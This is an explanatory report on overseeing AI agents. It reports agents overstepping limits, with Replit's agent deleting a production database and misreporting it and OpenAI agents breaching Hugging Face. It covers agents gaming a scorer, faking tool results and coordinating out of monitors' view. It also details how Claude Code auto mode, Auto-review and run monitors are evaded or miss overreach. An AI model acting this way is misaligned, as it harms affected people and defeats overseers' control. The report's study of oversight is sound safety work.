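Human moderators also looked at the pictures and decided they broke Google's rules, Pixel Envy notes. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness, TechSpot reports. Paediatricians had trained them to look for such signs, but nobody consulted a medical expert about the case. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, Google employees went through Mark's whole collection of family photos.

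The wider search made things worse for Mark when Google's staff flagged a six-month-old video of a child in bed with an unclothed woman. He couldn't remember the video, but thought he might have filmed his wife and son waking up one morning. Someone who already suspects abuse can mistake an innocent family video for further evidence.

Google rejected Mark's appeal after a few days with no further explanation, according to Slashdot, which quotes the *New York Times*. The San Francisco police had already begun investigating him and had obtained warrants for his data. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account even when he sent it evidence of their conclusion. A father in Houston had a similar experience, and neither man recovered his account.

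Google said in its defence that it follows US law in defining child sexual abuse material. A company has strong reasons to report a suspicious image quickly, and reviewers who see only a picture may be unable to tell why someone took it. Google's refusal to change the decision after the police had investigated is much harder to defend, because by then it had evidence that its reviewers had lacked. A person in the process could have used that evidence.

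Even when software correctly identifies child sexual abuse images, the user may not deserve a suspension. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes Mark Russo, an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained such images. Google's software correctly flagged the files. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get into his accounts for months.

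## AI agents that work in many steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task, each based on the results of earlier ones. While a moderator reviewing a suspended account has one decision to judge, an agent's reviewer has to judge the run, which is the whole sequence of steps with its inputs and outputs.

### The agent's cycle

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called a harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a cycle in which the model reads the task and the results so far, then chooses an action. The harness carries out the action by calling a tool, such as a web browser or a file editor, and passes the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops it.

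For example, a parent might ask an agent how much a family that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. The agent opens the aquarium's website, looks up ticket and pass prices, and calculates the savings, perhaps in 20 steps. If it can't find the price of a child's ticket, it can keep looking, ask the parent, or guess. The parent probably didn't think to tell it which to do.

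Some agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each one part of the job. Several sub-agents can work at once, which saves time, but each has its own record, so no single record shows how they reached the result. Sub-agents are also harder to stop, because they may keep running after somebody shuts down the agent that started them. *Risks and Controls* recommends passing the stop command on to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the command never arrives.

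### What makes a run hard to review

If ten sub-agents take 300 steps each, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each step needs 25 hours to read them all. A summary is quicker to read but leaves out most of the steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a programmer who looks over a short list of code changes after all the tests have passed. The programmer may never see the agent's riskiest decisions.

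An early mistake can also spoil everything that follows. If the agent guesses the wrong price for a child's ticket in step 6, its answer will be wrong even if its arithmetic in the next 14 steps is perfect. A reviewer who checks only those later steps will find no mistake. The problem is less severe in programming, where running the code quickly exposes many mistakes, than in law, where a qualified person has to check the work.

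Other runs end in a forbidden result even though each step looks acceptable. For example, a company might let an agent read customer records, save files in a shared folder and create public links to that folder. If the agent saves the records in the folder and then creates a public link, it has published them. A gate that checked each action separately would allow all three, because each is permitted on its own.

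The company could forbid that combination by blocking public links to any folder that contains customer data. But somebody has to think of each dangerous combination beforehand, and an agent with 50 kinds of action can arrange them in 125,000 sequences of three.

When several agents work together, their steps may not all appear in the same record. An agent that lacks permission for an action can ask an agent that has it to act instead, and the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. To prevent this, *Risks and Controls* recommends checking authority again at every privileged action and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

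If an agent acts every five seconds and a reviewer takes three minutes to reject an action, the agent can take another 36 steps in the meantime. Some of those steps may depend on the rejected action, so someone has to find and undo them too. Making the agent wait for the reviewer avoids this, but 20 three-minute waits add an hour to the task. The agent could instead work on a copy of the files and apply its changes only after approval, but that doesn't help with actions such as sending an e-mail.

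### How small risks add up

Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful act. The chance that all 200 steps in a run are harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one harmful act. The general formula is:

chance of at least one harmful act = 1 − (1 − chance per step)^(number of steps)

| Chance of harm per step | 10 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
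|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |

To keep the risk over 200 steps below 1%, the chance of a harmful act at each step would have to be about one in 20,000. A check that stopped nine out of ten harmful acts would cut the 18% to about 2%. With that check, a company with 1,000 such runs a day would still have about 20 in which a harmful act got through.

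The formula assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the chance of harm at each step is the same whatever happened earlier. In practice they are not, because each step builds on previous ones. An agent that has misunderstood which customers should get a refund will probably repeat the mistake throughout the list.

If an agent acts harmfully in 0.1% of its steps, 1,000 runs of 200 steps contain about 200 harmful acts. If the acts are independent, they affect about 181 runs, most of which contain only one. If they come from misunderstandings that each cause 20 harmful acts in a single run, they affect ten runs. Each run is then much less likely to go wrong, but does more damage when it does. The problem is also harder to find, because a reviewer who samples 50 of the 1,000 runs at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten.

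The risk can also change during a run. An agent that has tried every permitted approach without success may turn to forbidden ones, so step 180 may be more dangerous than step 5. The 18% figure is therefore a reason not to dismiss a tiny risk per step, but it isn't a forecast for any real agent.

### Finding errors in a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows the user a list of its steps with screenshots. The researchers ran three rounds of tests, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

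In the first round, participants ran several tasks at once, including the aquarium question. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the agent recorded adding three items to a food order. The participant believed the record, but the order contained only two of them.

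The second round compared different formats for summarizing finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may account for part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

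For the final round, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the full record, and compared it with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with each display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the study's percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
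| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original. The new display helped people catch errors faster, but it also made them more confident about the errors they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

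The study was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants probably did better than they would at work, because so many answers were wrong that they had good reason to be suspicious, and many of them redid the task themselves in the browser. Each judgement took nearly four minutes, so a company with 1,000 runs a day would need about 11 full-time reviewers, who might miss almost half of the wrong answers. However, these were factual mistakes on ordinary web tasks, and some harmful actions may be easier to spot.

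### When review can't keep up

*Risks and Controls* uses "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents do more than people can properly examine. Every additional agent makes the saturation worse. Automation bias and approval fatigue may set in long before a serious failure reveals the problem. The framework recommends that when reviewers reach their limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. A company that bought agents for their speed may be reluctant to slow the system or pause any agents.

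Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to people who supervise agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise.

Both papers appeared in August 2026, and neither measures these effects. Their arguments rest on earlier research, much of it about older kinds of automation or people using chatbots. Researchers have measured some of these effects, such as people missing errors in agents' records and approving dangerous commands. But the papers don't establish how many runs a person can review in a day before accuracy falls, or how quickly a person overseeing an agent loses skill.

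An organisation could measure the first of these itself. *Risks and Controls* suggests giving people plenty of time to examine past cases, then comparing their findings with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. It also suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job and identify where somebody could have intervened. A reviewer who can't do that when the outcome is known is unlikely to manage it while the agents are still working.

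Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better displays will be enough, because explanations can make people trust a system more than they should. The new display in the user study appears to have had that effect.

### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, one that a working application relied on. The user described the incident on X. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as an example of agents silently editing or deleting files. Their source is an eWeek report whose headline includes the words "wipes production database, then lies about it".

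Whether or not a program's false output should be called "lies", it is a good reason to check an agent's work directly rather than rely on the agent's own account, for example by looking at a database to see whether it still exists.

Reading the agent's record wouldn't have prevented the loss either, because a single step can delete a database. An agent limited to a test copy can't delete the live data, and requiring approval for deletions at least gives a person a chance to refuse. A backup limits the damage if the agent can't delete it too. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests even though it depends on credentials whose theft would also destroy the means of recovery.

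### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate them, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

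OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, covers the alerts and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from another such group, Redwood Research.

Some of the 898 tasks were impossible by mistake, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

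OpenAI's report describes the attack as a search for the answers to the tasks, while METR's report concludes that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI gives this account of what followed:

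| Date | What people and monitors saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
| 5 July | The package store had failed, and a monitor raised an alert. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and added restrictions. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
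| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. | Staff investigated, without yet suspecting a link to Hugging Face. |
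| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised them. | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and told Hugging Face that its models might be involved. |

The first security alert came two weeks before the intrusion, so detection wasn't the only problem. Responders traced the activity to the right test and found the message board, but the test continued. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or what it meant, although some of their staff had known about it since June.

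Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The decision of 27 June was harder than it now looks, because it isn't very surprising for an agent in a hacking test to scan a network. The discovery that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages was a better reason to stop.

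Agents could leave the first messages without breaking in, using the ordinary access that OpenAI had given them for installing software. A single note asking for a missing file would have looked harmless, but together the messages allowed hundreds of agents to organise an attack.

The attack spread quickly. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems. Once another agent had reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds stopped other work to join in. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. OpenAI blocked the tests nine days after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data.

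The sudden change after one message is strong evidence that the agents influenced each other, so a calculation that treated each agent as a separate risk would have been badly wrong. The 90% figure alone doesn't prove this influence, since each agent might have attacked anyway.

The risk also varied greatly between tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed to reason for longer. An average measured on short, solvable tasks would have greatly underestimated the danger.

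Even afterwards, people couldn't read the whole record. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. To read them all, each would have had to read 72 extremely long transcripts a day. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

METR also found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had replaced the real result of a tool call with a fake one. The fakes it found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning about tampering concerned the automatic scorer rather than human readers. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed larger fakes. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two reports may be about different logs, but METR published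 before seeing OpenAI's report and didn't try to check its claims.

METR also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the timeline of alerts depends on the company's own account. We can't tell from the incident how often agents in ordinary products do something similar, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype trained to be persistent, and OpenAI ran it without the protections it gives customers.

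OpenAI says that the AI system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that assessment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff let the test continue despite an alert. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

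## AI review of each action before it runs

An agent that acts every few seconds can take hundreds of steps in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to assess a serious alert. A gate prevents this by checking each action before it runs. People can't check actions well at that speed, so Anthropic and OpenAI have both assigned the task to a second AI model.

Claude Code's auto mode is the better documented of the two. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and reports that it missed a larger share of the dangerous actions that agents attempted in real work than it missed in the experiment.

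### Which actions the AI checks

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent starts by reading the test, which auto mode allows without an AI check because the file-reading tool is on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything. Users can add rules that allow particular commands, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that allows every Python command.

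The agent then corrects a source file. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder either. Its designers reasoned that developers can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.

Finally, the agent tries to use a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, to delete 12 branches from the team's shared server. A shell command goes to the third tier, an AI classifier, unless a rule already covers it. Web requests, changes to files outside the project and attempts to start a sub-agent also go to the classifier.

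The classifier compares the action with more than 20 blocking rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending private data elsewhere and switching off logs. It then considers a short list of exceptions and what the user asked for. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It should therefore block the deletion, since the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

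### A quick filter and a slower check

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the filter finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model considers the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check adds cost and delay to only a few.

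The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can reduce false positives but cannot catch dangerous actions that the filter missed. Any dangerous action that it wrongly clears adds to those misses.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file. A separate scanner looks for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

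This protection also hides useful evidence from the classifier. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing two alternatives. Showing the classifier the agent's explanations and tool results made it do worse on real cases in which an agent had overreached. Hiding the user's messages along with the explanations and results made it miss fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

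A short explanation may be more useful than a full one. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model review an AI agent's commands on 96 ambiguous requests, such as one to restart a service without saying which. The agent made unauthorised changes in 10 of the 96 runs when the reviewer saw only the user's words and the command. It did so in two when the reviewer also saw the agent's stated goal and a supporting quotation from the user, which software had checked was genuine.

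Part of the improvement came from the agent doing less. With the goal visible, it changed something in nine runs, compared with 20 without it, and left authorised work unfinished in 87 runs instead of 76. Wang and colleagues also used their own reviewer rather than Anthropic's classifier. Their agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment shows what a reviewer can lose by ignoring an honest explanation, but not how much harm a dishonest one would do.

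Sub-agents create another gap. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the main agent, but the classifier would treat them as the user's, so a task the user never wanted could look fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over. When the work comes back, it checks the sub-agent's actions again in case planted instructions have diverted the sub-agent, but at that point it only adds a warning.

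### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job without working around the block. The user doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and returns the decision to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the program shuts down.

This usually limits the loss from a false positive to one attempt rather than the whole task, but it also gives an agent pursuing a harmful result more than one try. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the classifier might recognise the same aim each time or repeat the same mistake.

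When a command mixes work that the user wants with work that they don't, refusing it also blocks the wanted work, and the agent has to try again with a narrower command. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the agent add a harmless extra job to each task. With a reviewer that could only approve or refuse, the agent finished the user's task in 16 of 30 runs. When the trusted model instead wrote each command itself and could leave out the extra job, the task was completed in 27 of 30 runs.

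### Error rates

These are the results that Anthropic published in March 2026:

| Test | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, along with about 11% of the overreaching ones. Those misses outweigh the benefit if a single one could destroy a company's data. But the filter alone would have been very disruptive. With its false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach its 20th refusal after about 235 harmless actions. With both stages, the rate was 0.4%, and the 20th refusal would come after about 5,000. Even then, if only one action in 1,000 were harmful, about five of every six refusals would be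 mistaken.

The 17% miss rate rests on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. If the classifier also misses such cases more often, the true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The agent then tries a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the code on a shared server. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

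*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that this uncertainty is unavoidable because a gate cannot observe what a user wants and can only estimate it. That is true, but some estimates are much safer than others. The gate has far less to guess when a user names the branch to delete than when a user asks for a tidy-up.

Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

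### Ambiguous requests and unchecked edits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that made consent especially hard to judge. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each test environment contained both things the user had authorised the agent to change and similar things it had to leave alone. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when there was also a job with a nearly identical name that the request didn't cover.

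The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let most of those through:

| Route taken by unauthorised actions | Blocked | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project, with no AI check | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 81.0% |

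The unchecked edits occurred because each test environment kept its records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the list of jobs instead. It wasn't trying to evade the gate, but the assumption that edits inside a project are low-risk fails when a file there controls something outside it, such as a company's servers.

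The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it checked, or 31.9%. A stricter classifier would therefore have blocked even more legitimate work. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so auto mode made little difference overall.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult. They also used artificial environments and a single Claude model, had another AI model judge most of the actions, and tested the version of auto mode available in April. Their miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, but it is a reason not to rely on the gate when a request is vague about its target and there are similar targets nearby.

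### Harm hidden inside a script

The text of a command may not show what it will do. For example, "make clean" runs whatever cleaning instructions the project contains, which might delete temporary files or could delete the source code. The classifier can check those instructions if the agent wrote them earlier in the session. If they were already in the project, the classifier may see only the command, because Anthropic doesn't show it the contents of files that the agent has read.

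*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a gate that runs an agent's command in a sealed environment with no network access and records what changes. An AI model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. If they do, the changes stay. Otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

One test used 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode's own check and in 6.9% with Caper in its place. The gap was much smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where the rates were 14.8% and 10.0%.

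Wu and colleagues used a GLM model as the agent and ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Their results are therefore not error rates for auto mode as Anthropic sells it. They also created the 102 tasks specifically to test hidden harm, which suits their method. But both gates used the same agent and the same reviewing model, so the result is good evidence that a reviewer needs to know a command's effects as well as its text.

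The report of effects also reduced false positives. Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. The median decision took about three seconds either way.

Caper can't test every action in advance. It can undo changes to files in its sealed environment, but it can't recall an e-mail or a payment, and a malicious program might do nothing harmful until it runs outside the test. Anthropic has since given auto mode's classifier some information of this kind, which by August 2026 included whether the agent was about to send code to a public or private destination and whether a command might discard unsaved work.

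### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's August data on flagged sessions come closest to showing whether the gate helps in practice. Serious harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. "Serious" meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

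The gap could come entirely from how the safety systems selected these sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and serious harm occurred in 24 of each. If the systems flagged all 24 harmful manual sessions and 357 harmless ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged manual sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged all 24 harmful auto mode sessions and 976 harmless ones, the rate among flagged auto mode sessions would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

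Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether something like this happened, because the post doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode. The comparison could also understate the gate's benefit if users leave auto mode running on longer jobs, where each session has more chances to go wrong. Anthropic could settle the question by assigning users to the two modes at random and counting harm across all their sessions.

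Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to insert artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks, but the classifier also caught about half of the unseen ones it had previously missed.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask permission to do anything outside those limits. A second Codex agent can answer these requests in place of the user, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product.

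Most actions never reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox already permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

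OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. Its input includes the results of tool calls and the updates the agent shows the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts. This should help it identify which job or file the agent means, but it also exposes the reviewer to misleading text. OpenAI's testers found ways to trick it into approving commands.

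The reviewer interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Users can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may refuse it again. This is slower than a simple override, but one careless click doesn't necessarily let the action through.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Users had approved all of the real requests, so the 99.1% measures agreement with people who may not have read them. The reviewer missed 9.7% of the artificial cases, compared with a 17% miss rate for Claude Code, but the two companies tested different cases and Anthropic's were real, so these figures don't show that Codex is safer.

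Anthropic commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against the same attacks. The firm planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the gate had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. This result is better evidence for AI gates in general, although OpenAI's competitor commissioned the test and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

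Trębacz and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee security and can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects to relying on AI to review actions because he considers it unpredictable by nature. He would rather trust a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also points out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the outside software a project lists, which could let in a version that an attacker has tampered with.

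A fixed limit is more dependable than an AI gate for any restriction it can express. A sandbox with no network access will stop an agent from uploading a password file, however persuasive the agent is. But many tasks need the network, and a rule that allows uploads to the company's own server will also allow files that don't belong there. An AI gate makes most sense for decisions that a fixed limit can't express. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to use it in isolated environments.

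### From a preview to the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a preview for teams. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main paid plans for individuals and teams. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, but sessions started by other programs still began with manual approval.

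On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the individual and team plans. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. A message sent to the wrong customer is harder to undo than a bad edit to a file, so the same miss rate could cause more lasting harm in other apps.

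A company can use auto mode and still follow Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's own rules for blocking an action or asking a person first apply before the classifier does. A company could therefore require an engineer's approval for every change to its customer database and let the AI review routine commands. The engineer would see those database changes even if the classifier would not have flagged them.

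## AI monitoring of whole runs, with escalation to people

A run monitor reads an agent's steps together, during the run or afterwards, and flags signs of trouble. It can catch combinations of actions that a gate checking one action at a time misses, such as saving customer records in a shared folder and later creating a public link to that folder.

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents receives nearly the whole record of a run, including the instructions, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). The monitor gives each suspicious run a category and a severity level, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. For the run that published the customer records, the category might be "data exposure" and the severity high. A useful alert also includes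 the evidence, here the two steps that published the records, so the person who receives it doesn't have to search through 300 others.

Someone, such as the agent's user or a security team, then has to act on the alert. Some systems pause the run before anyone has looked at it.

### Pausing a run or reviewing it afterwards

Suppose an agent acts every five seconds for two hours and takes its first harmful step after 20 minutes. The table compares four ways of checking the run, assuming each check takes three seconds and always detects the harm.

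| When the check happens | Actions that take effect, from the first harmful one | Waiting time added to the run | Steps read in a harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action, while the agent waits | 0 | 72 minutes | about 1 million |
| After every action, while the agent continues | 1 | none | about 1 million |
| Every 30 minutes | about 120 | none | 3,600 |
| Once, after the run ends | about 1,200 | none | 1,440 |

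The last column assumes that the monitor rereads the run from the beginning at each check. It can avoid most of that work by reading only the latest steps, but then it may not connect a public link with the records the agent saved an hour earlier.

Reviewing a run after it ends takes few resources and doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent's actions take effect before the review. That may be acceptable if the agent is editing code that nobody has used yet, though it is much worse if the agent is emailing customers.

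Pausing the run limits the damage but makes false alarms more disruptive. A mistaken pause at 2 a.m. can leave an overnight job idle until someone arrives in the morning. It can also leave work half done, such as a database that the agent has only partly moved.

### OpenAI's figures from March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. The monitor, which used the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, examined each session within 30 minutes of its end and sent suspicious cases to people. Tarre reports that it had covered tens of millions of runs and that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local setups.

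About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is about one in 20,000. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts averaged roughly seven a day, few enough for a small team to examine carefully. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the number of real problems was lower.

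The 30 minutes began when the session ended. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the monitor might not review it for almost six and a half hours.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This doesn't establish the miss rate. Suppose 200 runs contain serious misconduct. Employees report the 20 most obvious cases, and the monitor flags those 20 and 60 more. It has caught everything the employees reported but missed 120 of the 200 cases, or 60%.

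If the employees' reports were a random sample of all misconduct, catching 20 out of 20 would be fairly good evidence that the monitor works, because a monitor with a miss rate above 14% would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. But employees report what they can see, such as a missing file, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor too.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. The obvious method is to have people read a random sample of unflagged runs, but this is slow when misconduct is rare. If one unflagged run in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers need to read about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful run. At four minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours.

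Deliberate tests take less work because the testers know which runs are harmful. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company said the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several ways.

### The long-running model

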